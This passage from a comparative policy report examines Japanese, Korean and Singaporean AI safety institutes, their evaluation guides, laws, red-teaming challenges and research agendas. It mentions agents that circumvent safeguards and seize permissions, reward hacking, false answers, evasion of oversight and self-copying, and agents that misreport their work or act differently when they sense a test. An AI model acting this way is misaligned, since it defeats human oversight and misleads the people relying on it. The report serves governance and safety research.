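The Japanese text uses two words for what English calls "safety": the loanword *sēfuti* for AI safety as a whole, and the ordinary word *anzensei* for one element of it, avoiding harm to life, body, property, mind and the environment. *Anzensei* covers preventing both a massacre and a burn from a faulty robot, and the guide lists it alongside fairness and privacy. The definition does not rank these elements or separate harms by scale.

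### Ten perspectives, and then an eleventh

The current version of the guide, the Japan AI Safety Institute's *AIセーフティに関する評価観点ガイド（第1.20版）* (2026), turns the definition into "evaluation perspectives", the angles from which a company should examine its AI system. The guide had ten until July 2026, when the institute added an eleventh for AI agents, systems that plan and act with some independence.

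| Perspective | What a company checks | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| Control of toxic output | Whether the system withholds information useful for cyberattacks, terrorism or CBRN harm, and avoids abusive or discriminatory language | Catastrophic risk in part; otherwise offence and discrimination |
| Prevention of misinformation, disinformation and manipulation | Whether answers are accurate, and whether users know that a machine wrote them | Misinformation |
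| Fairness and inclusion | Whether answers are free of bias over race, gender or religion, and easy to read | Fairness |
| High-risk and unintended use | Whether the system could harm users' lives, property or rights, especially when they use it for something unplanned | Product safety and rights |
| Privacy protection | Whether outputs reveal personal data | Privacy |
| Ensuring security | Whether an attacker can make the system leak secrets, fail or run harmful code | Reliability under attack |
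| Explainability | Whether users can see the grounds for an answer | Reliability |
| Robustness | Whether outputs stay stable when inputs are garbled, reworded or hostile | Reliability |
| Data quality | Whether data are accurate, balanced and traceable | Reliability and fairness |
| Verifiability | Whether logs and technical records allow others to check the system | Reliability |
| Observation and control (agents only) | Whether people can notice and stop an agent that departs from its goal | Loss of control, mostly on a small scale |

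Of the original ten, only the first clearly covers catastrophic risk, and it lists CBRN hazards alongside cyberattacks and ordinary crime. To test for these, a company asks its system dangerous questions and checks that it refuses to answer. The British institute also measures how much a model can help a novice. A model could pass the Japanese test and still be dangerous if someone removed its safeguards.

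The 2025 edition also concentrated on direct effects on a system's end users, such as discrimination or exposure to abusive text. That limit is sensible for a company checking its own chatbot, but a biological weapon made with a chatbot's help would mostly harm people who had never used it. The institute acknowledged that wider effects on society are important and left the method for evaluating them to further discussion.

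The eleventh perspective is closer to the camp's concerns. The institute warns that when a company gives an agent more freedom, limits set in advance will not catch every problem, so it adds two further kinds of safeguard. Observation means continuous monitoring, for instance for tampering with the agent's memory or for gradual drift away from the user's goal as the agent runs for longer. Control means that people can step in to stop or correct the agent when monitoring reveals a problem. The listed risks include an agent that acts with hostility towards its user, and one that wins the user's trust to get round safeguards and seize permissions. Elsewhere, the institute warns that agents may give deliberately false answers or "hack" their rewards, a problem camp researchers had put on their agenda a decade earlier.

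The new text even touches on a technical dispute over whether to store a model's written reasoning, known as its chain of thought. The institute suggests that companies collect this reasoning to check whether an agent is acting in unintended ways, but notes an argument that storing it is bad for safety. As a compromise, it proposes encrypting the record and opening it after an incident.

This is still advice for firms deploying agents. A company following it would check that it can stop an agent, whereas a British test of loss of control would measure whether a model has the skills to escape. The institute said it made the revision because the use of agents was spreading. It seems to have taken up one of the camp's subjects because companies were buying agents, which would explain why it did so in 2026 and not in 2024.

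### Red teaming for companies

The institute published a second guide, on red teaming, in September 2024, a week after the first. It covers who should carry out an exercise, when to do it, how to plan and run it, and how to draw up improvements afterwards. The first guide, on evaluation, refers companies to the second for testing how well a system withstands malicious users. A red team works out in detail how an attack might unfold and then tries it on the real system, because a desk review would miss too much. In March 2025 the institute tried the method on a prototype and published the detailed procedure and report so that companies could repeat the exercise.

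The institute supplements this guide with a catalogue of known attacks. Murakami lists 11 kinds, including data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts what a model learns from, and prompt injection, in which hidden instructions take over a system. All 11 target the AI system. Red teams in the camp study such attacks too, but they also test whether a model will help someone with a weapon and look for signs that it is deceptive. Murakami's slides separate attacks on AI from attacks that use AI, but by May 2026 the institute had published far more work on attacks on AI.

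### A year of guides, standards and demonstrations

The status report covers the year to March 2026. In September 2025 the institute released free software that helps companies run the checks in its two guides. It published handbooks on data quality, on responding to AI incidents and on how a company should set up the role of chief AI officer. It helped run the study group that updates the *AI Guidelines for Business* and supplied officers for committees on international AI standards. More than 30 organisations joined its demonstration projects on robotics, healthcare, data quality and conformity assessment (showing that a product meets a standard). It also took part in the Network's joint tests.

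A company could use most of this output as soon as it is published, unlike much research on loss of control. Little of it concerns mass casualties. The Japan AI Safety Institute describes national security as something the United States had added to the scope of AI safety, which suggests that the institute sees it as outside the usual meaning. The institute also says that users find it easier to take up safety work connected with the use of AI than work that only "digs deeper" into safety.

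In October 2025 the institute convened a task force of AI companies, which put the reasoning behind this approach into one diagram. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *AIセーフティ評価環境 検討タスクフォース 検討報告書（2025年度版） 概要* (2026), a summary of the task force's findings, describes two ways to fail. An AI can be unsafe, which harms users and society and damages its maker's reputation, or it can be safe but so inconvenient that nobody wants it. Good evaluation should steer between the two. This is plainly right for a customer-service chatbot, since a bot that refuses every question is useless. People in the camp would object that the two failures aren't comparable when the first involves a pandemic, because a company can win back lost customers.

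### The easiest country in the world for AI

Japan's AI law, which parliament passed in May 2025 and took full effect that September, reflects the same wish for balance. The Cabinet Office's page on the law, *人工知能関連技術の研究開発及び活用の推進に関する法律（ＡＩ法）*, explains that Japan lagged in developing and using AI while many citizens were anxious about the risks. The law therefore aims both to promote innovation and to address risk. It requires the government to issue guidelines in line with international norms, which in practice means the Hiroshima process. The government can also investigate cases in which AI violates people's rights and give companies guidance and advice.

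The institute provides technical help with those investigations. Their subjects, according to the Cabinet Office, include deepfakes, breaches of intellectual property, misinformation, and discrimination by biased systems in schools and hiring. These are mostly the ethics camp's concerns, and the law gives the institute a continuing reason to work on them.

In December 2025 the government adopted a Basic Plan under the law, with the goal of making Japan the easiest country in the world to develop and use AI. The Cabinet Office's draft of April 2026 gives the institute the same purpose and derives three missions from it. The institute should help good AI products spread by acting as a hub for safety information, strengthen Japanese industry through international standards, and help deter events that threaten national security, including those in which AI endangers people's lives and property.

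The third mission would fit the AI safety camp's concerns, but it comes last, under a purpose concerned with growth. The Japanese government sees no contradiction, because it expects people to adopt AI more readily if they trust it. Murakami accordingly describes voluntary rules as a way to remove barriers to adoption. The argument works for faults that customers notice, such as leaked data or insulting answers. It is weaker for a popular, useful model that also helps a few people build weapons, because safety and ease of use then conflict, and the draft does not specify which should take priority.

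### What the reforms have changed

On 19 December 2025 a committee of the governing Liberal Democratic Party called for urgent reform of the institute. The committee wanted developers around the world to commission the institute to evaluate frontier models before release, and it named the British institute as the benchmark. The same day the prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, ordered the institute to expand towards the size of its British counterpart. A supplementary budget provided ¥8.8 billion.

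In its draft plan, the Cabinet Office wrote with unusual frankness that the institute had been unable to build its own evaluation tools or carry out evaluations. The institute had relied on the work of national research bodies and contractors such as the electronics company NEC, and published the results under its own name. It had not looked for backdoors, deliberate malfunctions or attempts to steer users' opinions. The Cabinet Office blamed a shortage of staff and money, which had left the institute producing only guides for companies.

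That explanation is fair for testing, but it doesn't account for the definition of safety. Listing catastrophe first in the definition would have taken no more work.

Under the plan, the institute should be able to run its own AI evaluations and find out whether new models are open to serious misuse. It would start with new products from companies that have signed a cooperation agreement with it, and move from language models to agents and robots. A roadmap to fiscal 2028 lists evaluations of whether AI can help make chemical and biological weapons on the same line as deepfakes and copyright infringement. The roadmap includes artificial general intelligence as a milestone, but none of its tasks explicitly addresses loss of control.

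The institute's official tasks have therefore changed, and its practice has begun to change too. In May 2026 Murakami said the institute was still working towards the ability to evaluate AI "like UK AISI". In the slides, the need was urgent because Anthropic had held back its model Mythos from public release over its skill in cyberattacks, and the British institute was already testing such models. According to Japan Herald's *Japan to enhance global cooperation on AI risks*, the government also had Mythos in mind a month later when it drafted a revision of the Basic Plan, only six months after adopting it. The draft put new emphasis on AI-enabled cyberattacks and strengthened measures against misinformation.

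On 18 November 2026 a Cabinet Office working group outlined a change to the law that would place binding duties on providers of powerful AI that people could misuse for cyberattacks or for terrorism with CBRN materials or explosives. Providers would have to take safety measures and report to the state. The 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直しの骨子案、罰則は報告や命令に従わない場合に限る 海外事業者も対象* (2026) reports that the rules would also cover foreign companies and penalise only providers that defied an order or a demand for a report. The draft may still be softened, but it singles out mass-casualty misuse for compulsory rules. The institute's own guide does not rank such misuse above other risks.

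### Japan on the five marks

The institute's stated purpose is to spread trustworthy AI and strengthen industry. Its third mission is to protect against threats to life and national security. These priorities put it well outside the AI safety camp, although the third mission has become more important since December 2025.

The institute's guides cover fairness, privacy, misinformation and reliability far more fully than catastrophic risks. It added checks on AI agents in July 2026 and plans to test whether models can help with chemical and biological weapons.

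The institute's director is an executive at an insurance group, and many of its staff come from public agencies. It is now hiring researchers, and the Cabinet Office has asked ministries to lend it about 13 officials. Five would work on data quality, certification, and guidelines for fields such as healthcare and finance, and three would work on AI security and national security. There is no sign that people have moved between the AI safety camp and the institute, as they did during the UK institute's early hiring.

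The institute is publicly funded, and its main partners are Japanese research bodies and companies. In October 2025 it signed an agreement with Anthropic to share evaluation methods and develop benchmarks, which could bring it closer to research on frontier models. Takaichi met Anthropic's chief executive the same day and said she hoped for more investment in Japan, so commerce also played a part in the agreement.

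Japan's institute has kept "safety" in its name and wrote that it attended an AI summit in India partly to raise Japan's profile in the "international AI safety community". But the Cabinet Office distinguishes a "Japan model" from the British and American one. In the Japanese model, government and industry build benchmarks together, and the state uses them to evaluate AI and help write voluntary and binding rules.

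Japan's institute thus shares a few of the camp's priorities, more than it did in 2024, but almost none of its identity. Cyberattacks and the prospect of AI-aided terrorism have moved it towards the camp's subjects, but the ministries directing this work came to those subjects through national security.

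## Which harms does Korea's institute put first?

In its written mandate, Korea's institute singles out AI that helps people make chemical or biological weapons and AI that evades human oversight, dangers the AI safety camp would also choose. But in a long interview in November 2026, its director spoke mostly about smaller harms, such as deleted files and unfair exams, and the institute's most detailed published results are about AI office assistants that leak private data. Korea's mandate covers catastrophic risk more clearly than Japan's does, but outsiders can see little of how the institute tests for it.

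### An institute older than its law

The institute opened on 27 November 2024 in Pangyo, a technology district south of Seoul. It belongs to the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), a public laboratory under the Ministry of Science and ICT. Its first director is Kim Myung-joo, a professor of information security already known in Korea for work on AI ethics. At the opening, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Global Solidarity and Public-Private Cooperation Hub*, Kim promised to assess and reduce AI's risks and to help Korean companies with risks that make them less competitive abroad.

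The National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act a month later, so the institute predates its legal basis, as the Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* points out. The Act's purpose clause lists human rights and dignity alongside national competitiveness in CSET's translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*. Article 12 provides for the institute. The science ministry described the institute's task as protecting people's lives, bodies and property, which, like the Japanese word *anzensei*, covers harm of any size.

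Article 32 places duties on companies whose models needed the most computing power to train. The law firm Cooley's guide, *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026), puts the threshold at 10²⁶ floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps a computer performs during training. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea's New AI Framework Act*, a company above the threshold must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and report to the ministry. Other articles cover "high-impact" AI in fields such as healthcare, energy and hiring, whatever the size of the model.

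Article 32 is the part of the Act closest to the camp's thinking, because it treats a model's scale as a warning sign before anyone has found a harmful use for the model. Jie (2026) reported in *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* that when the Act took effect on 22 January 2026, the government believed that no model in Korea or abroad met the article's criteria and that no Korean service yet counted as high-impact. The government also promised at least a year without investigations or penalties. After that, a company that ignores an order to correct a breach risks a fine of up to 30 million won (about $20,000), which is small for a developer of a model that large.

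The technology think tank ITIF objects to the threshold itself in *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), arguing that computing power predicts risk poorly. It proposes giving the institute a role after deployment. Parliament has so far focused on other changes. The amendments due to take effect from July 2026 mainly promote the use of AI, for instance in government offices, according to the law firm Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026).

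### What the director worries about

Eight days before the institute's second anniversary, Kim gave an interview to ZDNet Korea, a technology news site. The article's title, *김명주 AI안전연구소장 "AI 위험은 이제 시작, 쓰지 않은 사람도 피해자 된다"* (김, 2026), quotes Kim's warning that AI's risks are only beginning and that people who never used it will be among the victims.

Kim's concern starts with agents, which can delete a file or make a payment by themselves, whereas a chatbot's bad answer does no damage until someone acts on it. The person harmed may have no connection with AI except being affected by a task that someone else delegated to an agent. Kim's view of who needs protection is therefore wider than that of the 2025 edition of Japan's evaluation guide, which concentrated on harm to a system's own users.

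Kim, interviewed on the day of Korea's national university entrance exam, used cheating as an example. Candidates who secretly get answers from AI put honest ones at a disadvantage. Invigilators can hardly tell AI glasses from ordinary ones, and makers can build the same cameras and transmitters into other objects, so a search for known products will always miss the newest devices.

Kim wants people to decide in advance what information an AI agent may see and what it may do, and to approve any action that is hard to reverse, such as deleting important files or spending money. Since nobody can watch every step of an agent that moves between programs, Kim also wants a second AI to monitor it, and logs that let investigators find out why it acted as it did. The camp's research on AI control also uses AI monitors, but it assumes the model may be trying to get past them, while Kim was talking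 about mistakes and overly broad permissions.

Much of the plan for the institute's third year concerns the public. The institute intends to open a portal, as early as the start of 2027, where people can report harm from AI and get information or a referral to the right agency. The institute and the ministry launched a group of 80 volunteers on 12 November who report errors and dangers. The institute checks their reports, uses them in its research and passes them to the companies involved.

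Kim also wants other countries to recognise Korean evaluation results, so that companies need not repeat similar tests in every market. This aim would suit a standards body as much as a safety institute, and Kim defended it by arguing that domestic evaluation shouldn't add another burden on business. The institute provides evidence but doesn't license AI products or stop their release. Companies and the government decide whether to release a model or restrict its dangerous functions.

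An interview for general readers on exam day will lean towards harms they recognise, so it is weak evidence of how the institute divides its time. Kim did mention a graver danger, AI that helps make dangerous chemicals, when explaining why evaluation needs many kinds of specialist. Kim said that evaluating it takes different expertise from evaluating an AI that gets teenagers addicted. Kim did not rank the two, as someone from the AI safety camp probably would have.

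### Forty-two models and few scores

The institute evaluated 42 Korean and foreign models between January 2025 and April 2026. The list it published in May 2026 gave little more than the models' names and the items tested, according to ZDNet Korea's *'깜깜이' 평가 벗는다* (2026), whose title refers to evaluation in the dark.

The institute's first public result was for Kanana Essence 1.5, a model from the Korean internet company Kakao that handles images as well as text. The institute evaluated it with the Telecommunications Technology Association, a standards body. In December 2025 the ministry announced that Kanana had scored higher on various safety benchmarks than Meta's Llama 3.1 and Mistral AI's Mistral 0.3 (MLex, *South Korea conducts first AI-model safety evaluation in bid to develop expertise*, 2025). Both rivals dated from 2024, so the result shows only that Kanana was safer than two older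 models of similar size. Kakao has since published its own safety tests, and Edaily reports that the company plans to make them a regular step before release.

The institute also evaluated the safety of models in a government contest to build Korean foundation models. The first round eliminated consortia led by Naver Cloud and NC AI, according to The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* (2026). Money Today (2026) reported that in the second round, in August 2026, safety was one of seven areas in a public agency's benchmark, alongside areas such as mathematics and command of Korean. On a separate international index of general ability, the best of the four remaining teams scored 11.9 points out of 25. ZDNet Korea reported in June that people in the industry suspected the institute's silence was linked to such gaps, since full results would have shown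 how far Korean models lagged behind the American ones.

Kim says that the institute took part in assessments at Kakao and the National Assembly before they put AI to use. The British institute, by contrast, tests models before their public release. The ministry confirmed in August that the Korean institute had never done this and had no legal channel for doing so, according to Money Today's *Can't verify safety before launch?* (2026). An organisation can request a check on a system it is about to adopt even if the underlying model has been on sale for months. Such a check protects the organisation and the people it serves, but it comes too late to keep a dangerous model off the market. Kim described access to unreleased models as the institute's main unsolved problem.

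In June 2026 the institute decided to disclose more. Kim promised to publish as much as possible of future evaluations unless the company concerned refused, which still lets companies keep embarrassing results private. Some models would also remain anonymous.

### Agents that leak office secrets

The new policy began with a joint study by the Korean and Singaporean institutes. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh et al., 2026) tested whether AI agents would expose sensitive information while trying to help. The researchers gave the agents 12 routine jobs and access to tools such as email, calendars, databases and code repositories. Nobody attacked the agents or asked them for anything improper.

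In one Korean scenario, an agent passes a VIP customer's request to two outside partners. The partner that registers the customer must not see names or payment details, and the partner that makes the delivery must not see the contract terms. In another, an agent copies software settings from a private repository to a public one but must leave out the passwords.

Three anonymous models each attempted every job ten times at each institute. A fourth model played the human user and graded each run on yes-or-no criteria, some for doing the job correctly and others for handling data safely. The two institutes wrote the scenarios together but built their test systems separately, to see whether the system affected the results.

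| Agent | Runs with no error of either kind, Korea's system | Runs with no error of either kind, Singapore's system |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 21 of 120 (18%) | 22 of 116 (19%) |
| Model B | 40 of 120 (33%) | 55 of 115 (48%) |
| Model C | 27 of 120 (23%) | 24 of 112 (21%) |

Even the best agent made some error in more than half its runs. An agent's ability to do the job often did not match its care with data. Baek and colleagues found that in Korea's runs of the Korean scenarios, Model A did the whole job correctly 70% of the time, but met every safety criterion in only 40% of the runs where the graders could apply those criteria. Some agents claimed to have done things they had not done, and some behaved as if they knew they were in a simulation. The AI safety camp also worries about the latter behaviour, because a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than elsewhere.

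An earlier round shows how unreliable such numbers can be. Singapore AISI's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026) covers 660 runs with a different set of models. The strongest agent completed 39% of its runs without error on Singapore's system and 8% on Korea's, although the scenarios were the same. The institutes attributed the gap to differences in their set-ups. The weakest agent failed so early in Korea's runs that 82% of the safety checks never applied. When people reviewed a tenth of the runs, they disagreed with the AI judge on 18% of its safety verdicts. The two systems agreed more closely in the second round, which is a reason to trust its results more.

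Baek and colleagues agree that research on dangerous capabilities and malicious attacks is valuable, but argue that leaks in ordinary use should count equally as a "first-order" concern. They have considered the camp's ranking of harms and disagree with it. A leaked password can lead to something much worse, but most harms in these scenarios are breaches of privacy or confidence, which companies have good commercial reasons to prevent.

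### Weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control

The strongest evidence on the other side is Korea AISI's own account of its work, *AI Safety Assessment*, which gives two examples of risks that need intensive management at national level. One is a model that could help someone develop, produce or acquire chemical or biological weapons. The other is a model that could get round human oversight by bypassing safeguards, by manipulation and deception, or by copying itself without explicit human consent. Japan's institute has no comparable list, and its definition of safety doesn't mention models that copy themselves.

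The institute attributes these examples to "global discussions", and its wording closely follows a statement ministers agreed at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Korea co-hosted that summit, so adopting its language was a natural diplomatic step and does not prove that the institute's researchers share the fear behind it. Korea AISI's *AI Safety Policy* also lists many other duties. They include finding weaknesses that AI creates in national infrastructure, but also researching AI ethics and literacy, studying AI's effects on jobs and the environment, and advising companies on foreign regulations.

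Testing seems to follow the mandate at least in part. The ministry told Money Today that the institute's evaluations covered offensive cyber skills. *AI도 '스트레스 테스트' 한다……한국의 'AI 안전 시험장' 가보니* (정, 2026), an ETNews report on a visit to the institute in autumn 2026, describes tests of the latest models for risks in cybersecurity, national security and the autonomous behaviour of agents. Kim said in the November interview that single security puzzles were no longer enough, and that evaluators should test whether a model can find a weakness, break into a system and reach its goal, which takes more time and computing power. The British institute's simulated attacks on networks work in the same way.

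Agreements with developers also point in this direction. In June 2026 the institute agreed with OpenAI to share methods and benchmarks for high-risk areas. The next day, the ministry and Anthropic agreed on red teaming of autonomous agents and tests of how easily people could misuse models in Korean. The ministry had signed a similar agreement with Google DeepMind in April.

But the institute isn't the only agency working in this field, and with six technical evaluators by Korea's own count, it could hardly cover the field alone. When Korea gained access to an OpenAI model specialised in cybersecurity, a different agency under the ministry, the Korea Internet & Security Agency, began the practical tests, according to Edaily's *KISA, GPT-5.5 사이버 테스트…AI 보안 대응 산업화 시동* (2026). The known results also don't show how much weight the institute gives to cyberattacks. A list of test items can show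 that it looked at them, but not whether one evaluator spent a week on them or the whole team spent a year.

### Forecasts made from the news

The institute's quarterly forecast report is closer to a summary of what journalists have been writing about than a ranking of the dangers the institute expects.

Jang, Choi and colleagues collected 125 major news articles from August to October for the November 2025 edition of *AI Safety Forecast Report*. They identified 232 keywords, mapped 849 links between them, and ranked the keywords by three measures of centrality. Weighted degree adds up the strength of a keyword's links. Eigenvector centrality gives more weight to links with well-connected keywords. Betweenness counts how often a keyword lies on the shortest path between two others, so it picks out words that connect separate topics. "Chatbot", for example, came sixth on betweenness but wasn't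 in the top 20 on weighted degree.

A group of experts used the rankings to write three scenarios. In the first, regulation and standards organise AI safety. In the second, frontier companies set expectations through their own testing. In the third, the United States and China reject each other's safety standards as rivalry grows. The report gives no probabilities for the scenarios.

According to Korea AISI's notice of the fourth report, the leading keyword changed with each edition, from "risk" in August 2025 to the United States, then "regulation", and then "governance" in May 2026. In the fifth report, in September 2026, "AISI" ranked first on all three measures and "Anthropic" second. Korea AISI warns in its notice of that report that the ranking reflects the institute's own interests and the news it monitors. The warning is necessary because following news about AI safety institutes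 makes them more prominent in the results.

How often a topic is covered is also a poor guide to how dangerous it is. The November 2025 rankings placed "terror" and "weapon" among the 20 best-connected keywords on the eigenvector measure, while no top-20 list included loss of control, discrimination or privacy. Yet the institute's main published experiment concerns private data, so the rankings don't show that it cares about terrorism and not about privacy. The experts' scenarios are more informative because someone chose them. In the fifth report, one describes companies competing to make agents safe, and another describes cybersecurity, CBRN hazards and autonomous weapons merging with national security policy. The institute evidently follows catastrophic risks, but in these reports mainly as a matter of policy and geopolitics.

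### Colleagues in Tokyo, reading from London

Korea AISI describes itself as a global research institute and a hub for the Asia-Pacific region. The Network met in Seoul in July 2026. In October the Korean and Japanese institutes held their first joint technical workshop, a two-day meeting of 30 people. According to 日本時事新聞, the Korean side presented its policy research, evaluations and red teaming of models that accept images or sound as well as text. The Japanese side presented its demonstration projects. The two institutes announced no joint plan.

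Both were interested in evaluation across languages and cultures. Kim notes that the same model can get different safety scores in English and Korean, so a foreign test may miss faults that Korean users will encounter. This is partly a matter of fair and accurate service, but it also bears on catastrophic risk. If a model refuses to explain a nerve agent in English but complies in Korean, anyone with a translation program can get around its safeguards.

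The institute also knows the camp's literature. In March 2026 it published an official Korean edition of the International AI Safety Report, the survey of research that Yoshua Bengio chairs, with Korean examples added. In 2024, before the institute was founded, 유, 노 and colleagues at a government-funded software policy institute reported experts' warnings that a superintelligent AI could escape control and threaten human existence, as well as more familiar problems such as inaccuracy, deepfakes and cyberattacks. Two of the study's four authors have the same names as researchers who later wrote the safety institute's forecast and agent reports. If they are the same people, they came to the subject through Korean public research. Korea has included the camp's gravest concerns in the institute's mandate without recruiting from the camp to pursue them. The institute's host and director come from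 outside the camp, and its partners are companies, standards bodies and other governments' institutes. It has no ties like the British institute's to Epoch AI and METR.

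## How does Singapore combine product testing with research on loss of control?

Singapore has a link to the AI safety camp that Japan and Korea lack, but through the government's conferences rather than the institute's laboratory. Since 2025 the government has invited some of the camp's best-known researchers to write a shared agenda for safety research with Chinese scientists, AI companies and officials. The agenda includes a section on loss of control. The institute's own tests cover biased answers, leaked data and languages other than English.

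### A new role for an existing centre

Singapore's AI safety institute began as the Digital Trust Centre, which the country launched at Nanyang Technological University in June 2022, more than a year before the Bletchley summit, to develop "trust technologies". These include tools that analyse data without exposing it and tools that verify how an AI system performs, according to *Singapore grows trust in the digital environment* by the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the government agency for the digital economy. IMDA made the centre Singapore's AI safety institute on 22 May 2024, during the Seoul summit, according to Nanyang Technological University's *Digital Trust Center designated as Singapore's AI Safety Institute* (2024).

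The institute's funding also predates it. IMDA and the National Research Foundation gave the centre a S$50 million grant starting in October 2022. This is the $37 million that Araujo and colleagues recorded for Singapore. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *About Us* lists the centre's aims, which include training 100 researchers, helping companies bring trust technologies to market and giving businesses a place to experiment with data sharing. The grant is therefore not evidence that Singapore feared a catastrophe from AI.

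IMDA is the institute's lead agency. It sets policy, deals with other countries' institutes and shares the technical work with the centre. It also promotes Singapore's digital industry, regulates it and tries to make sure technology leaves nobody behind. Officials with all three jobs have good reason to treat safety as a condition for selling and using AI, much as Japan's government does.

### Testing the whole application

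Singapore's testing programme predates its institute. In 2022 it launched AI Verify, a framework and set of software tools that let companies show they use AI responsibly. Lee (2026), in *AI may need aviation-style safety regulations to gain trust*, describes it as a way to check whether an AI system's results are fair and robust. An AI Verify Foundation followed in June 2023 to work on international standards (Microsoft, *Singapore launches AI Verify Foundation*, 2023). On 31 May 2024, nine days after the institute's designation, the government launched Project Moonshot, a toolkit for developers who build applications on large language models. Abdullah (2024), in *Singapore rolls out toolkit to test generative AI safety*, quotes the minister, Josephine Teo, as saying it should make AI safer to use and enable innovation. The institute has since used Moonshot in the Network's joint tests of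 agents in several languages.

Companies use these tools voluntarily. *From dialogue to delivery* (Russo, O'Connor, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) describes Singapore's approach as a combination of existing law, voluntary guidance, AI Verify and continued testing, which the government updates as it learns more. In May 2026 Teo announced a programme to accredit independent AI testers, so that companies adopting an AI system know whose test results to trust.

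Much of this work concerns whole applications. A bank's chatbot, for example, consists of a language model, the bank's instructions to it, a connection to customer records and perhaps a filter on its answers. Even a model that handles data well can leak an account number if the bank gives it access to the wrong records, and a good filter can catch a weaker model's mistakes. Testing the model alone would miss both effects, so IMDA devoted its 2026 red-teaming challenge to data leaks from complete applications. More than 80 people from 14 Asian countries took part, according to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026).

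This is the right approach for a bank, but a poor way to find out what someone else could do with a frontier model. If the bank's chatbot refuses to discuss nerve agents, the refusal may come from the bank's filter, which a terrorist using the same model elsewhere wouldn't face.

### Looking for bias in Asian languages

The first red-teaming challenge, in late 2024, instead tested whether language models repeat cultural stereotypes from the Asia-Pacific region. IMDA ran it with Humane Intelligence, the nonprofit from which the British taskforce had recruited. The organisers suspected that safeguards designed mainly for Western users would fail more often elsewhere. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025) describes the exercise in unusual detail.

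IMDA worked with nine partner organisations, including the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the University of Tokyo and the Korean company Naver. Through them it recruited experts in fields such as linguistics, sociology and cultural studies. In online workshops, the experts chose the three kinds of bias that mattered most in each country. Gender, religion and social class came up in several countries. The Indian group added caste, and the Korean group added physical appearance.

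The participants then tried to get biased answers from four models: Anthropic's Claude 3.5, Meta's Llama 3.1, Cohere's Aya and Singapore's SEA-LION. Each country's team tested three of these models, labelled with code names, once in English and once in a regional language. IMDA told participants to write as ordinary users would, not as attackers. The scoring rewarded a wide range of examples and favoured those that needed only one prompt, because IMDA wanted to turn the examples into an automated benchmark later. Trained annotators decided which submitted answers were harmful.

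| Stage | Participants | Answers submitted | Answers accepted as biased |
|---|---|---|---|
| In Singapore, 3–6 November 2024 | 54 experts from 9 countries | 2,209 | 1,335 (60%) |
| Online, 9–20 December 2024 | 308 people from 7 countries | 3,104 | 1,887 (61%) |

In the Singapore stage, 86.1% of the accepted examples of bias took only one prompt each. Flattering questions worked especially well. Models that might have refused to name the poorest city in China would name the richest, and would also name a Korean province as having the prettiest people. Gender bias was the largest category, with 26.1% of the accepted examples.

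Regional languages accounted for 69.4% of the accepted examples and English for 30.6%. IMDA takes this as a sign that safeguards are weaker outside English, but warns that the participants' own language skills affected the result. The figures are also shares of successful attempts, not failure rates, so a model could produce most of the biased answers in Thai simply because people tried harder in Thai.

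The challenge gave other countries a method they could copy, and IMDA reported that an Indian government body planned a similar exercise. The challenge belongs with the AI ethics camp's work in both subject and partner, but IMDA calls it AI safety, and the institute's website at one time presented it as support for the Network's testing.

### Who wrote the Singapore Consensus?

The government's other large project began after the Paris AI summit of February 2025, where the US and UK refused to sign the joint declaration. On 26 April, more than 100 researchers, company staff and officials from 11 countries met in Singapore for the International Scientific Exchange on AI Safety. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Tegmark, Mindermann, Casper and colleagues, 2025) came out of that meeting and appeared two weeks later.

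Eight academics planned it and prepared the first draft. They included Yoshua Bengio; Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who has long written about keeping AI under human control; and Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute. Two of the eight worked at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Two IMDA officials helped coordinate the writing. The draft drew on the International AI Safety Report and on research agendas from the UK institute, NIST, OpenAI, Anthropic and others. The participants then commented on the draft over several rounds.

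The contributors came from many of the camp's organisations, including METR, Redwood Research, Apollo Research and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded. Others came from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Humane Intelligence, and the institutes of Japan, Korea, France and the UK. All contributed as individuals, so the text does not bind their employers.

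The Singapore Consensus covers only technical research on general-purpose AI and leaves out policy, so the agreement is narrower than the word "consensus" suggests. People who disagree about whether governments should slow AI down can still agree that somebody should study how to switch off an AI agent.

Tegmark and colleagues divide the research into three areas:

- risk assessment, which measures how severe and how likely a harm is
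- development, which covers specifying what a system should do, building it and verifying that it does so
- control, which covers monitoring a system in use and intervening when it goes wrong

The risk assessment part has a section on loss of control, which covers the possibilities that people give up control passively or that AI systems undermine it in pursuit of their own goals. To assess the risk, researchers would measure whether a system has the abilities it would need to undermine control, such as evading oversight, persuading people, acquiring money and computing power, and carrying out cyberattacks. They would also measure how often the system uses those abilities against its developer's wishes.

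The section acknowledges disagreement about loss of control. It assesses AI in 2025 as not capable enough for a real loss of control, and quotes the International AI Safety Report on the years ahead: "some consider it implausible, some consider it likely to occur". It then cites the one-sentence 2023 statement on extinction and calls for research that could narrow the disagreement. One suggestion is to calculate how often a chain of oversight would succeed if weaker AI systems supervised stronger ones.

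The camp's concerns also appear elsewhere in the text under milder headings. For example, the chapter on "trustworthy, secure and reliable" systems discusses reward hacking, power-seeking and sabotage by AI.

### What changed between the two editions

A second meeting, on 18 and 19 May 2026, led to a revised edition in July, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026).

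| | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Leading committee | Planning committee of 8 academics | Steering committee of 14, including all 8 from 2025 and an IMDA official |
| Main areas | Risk assessment, development, control | The same three, plus societal resilience |
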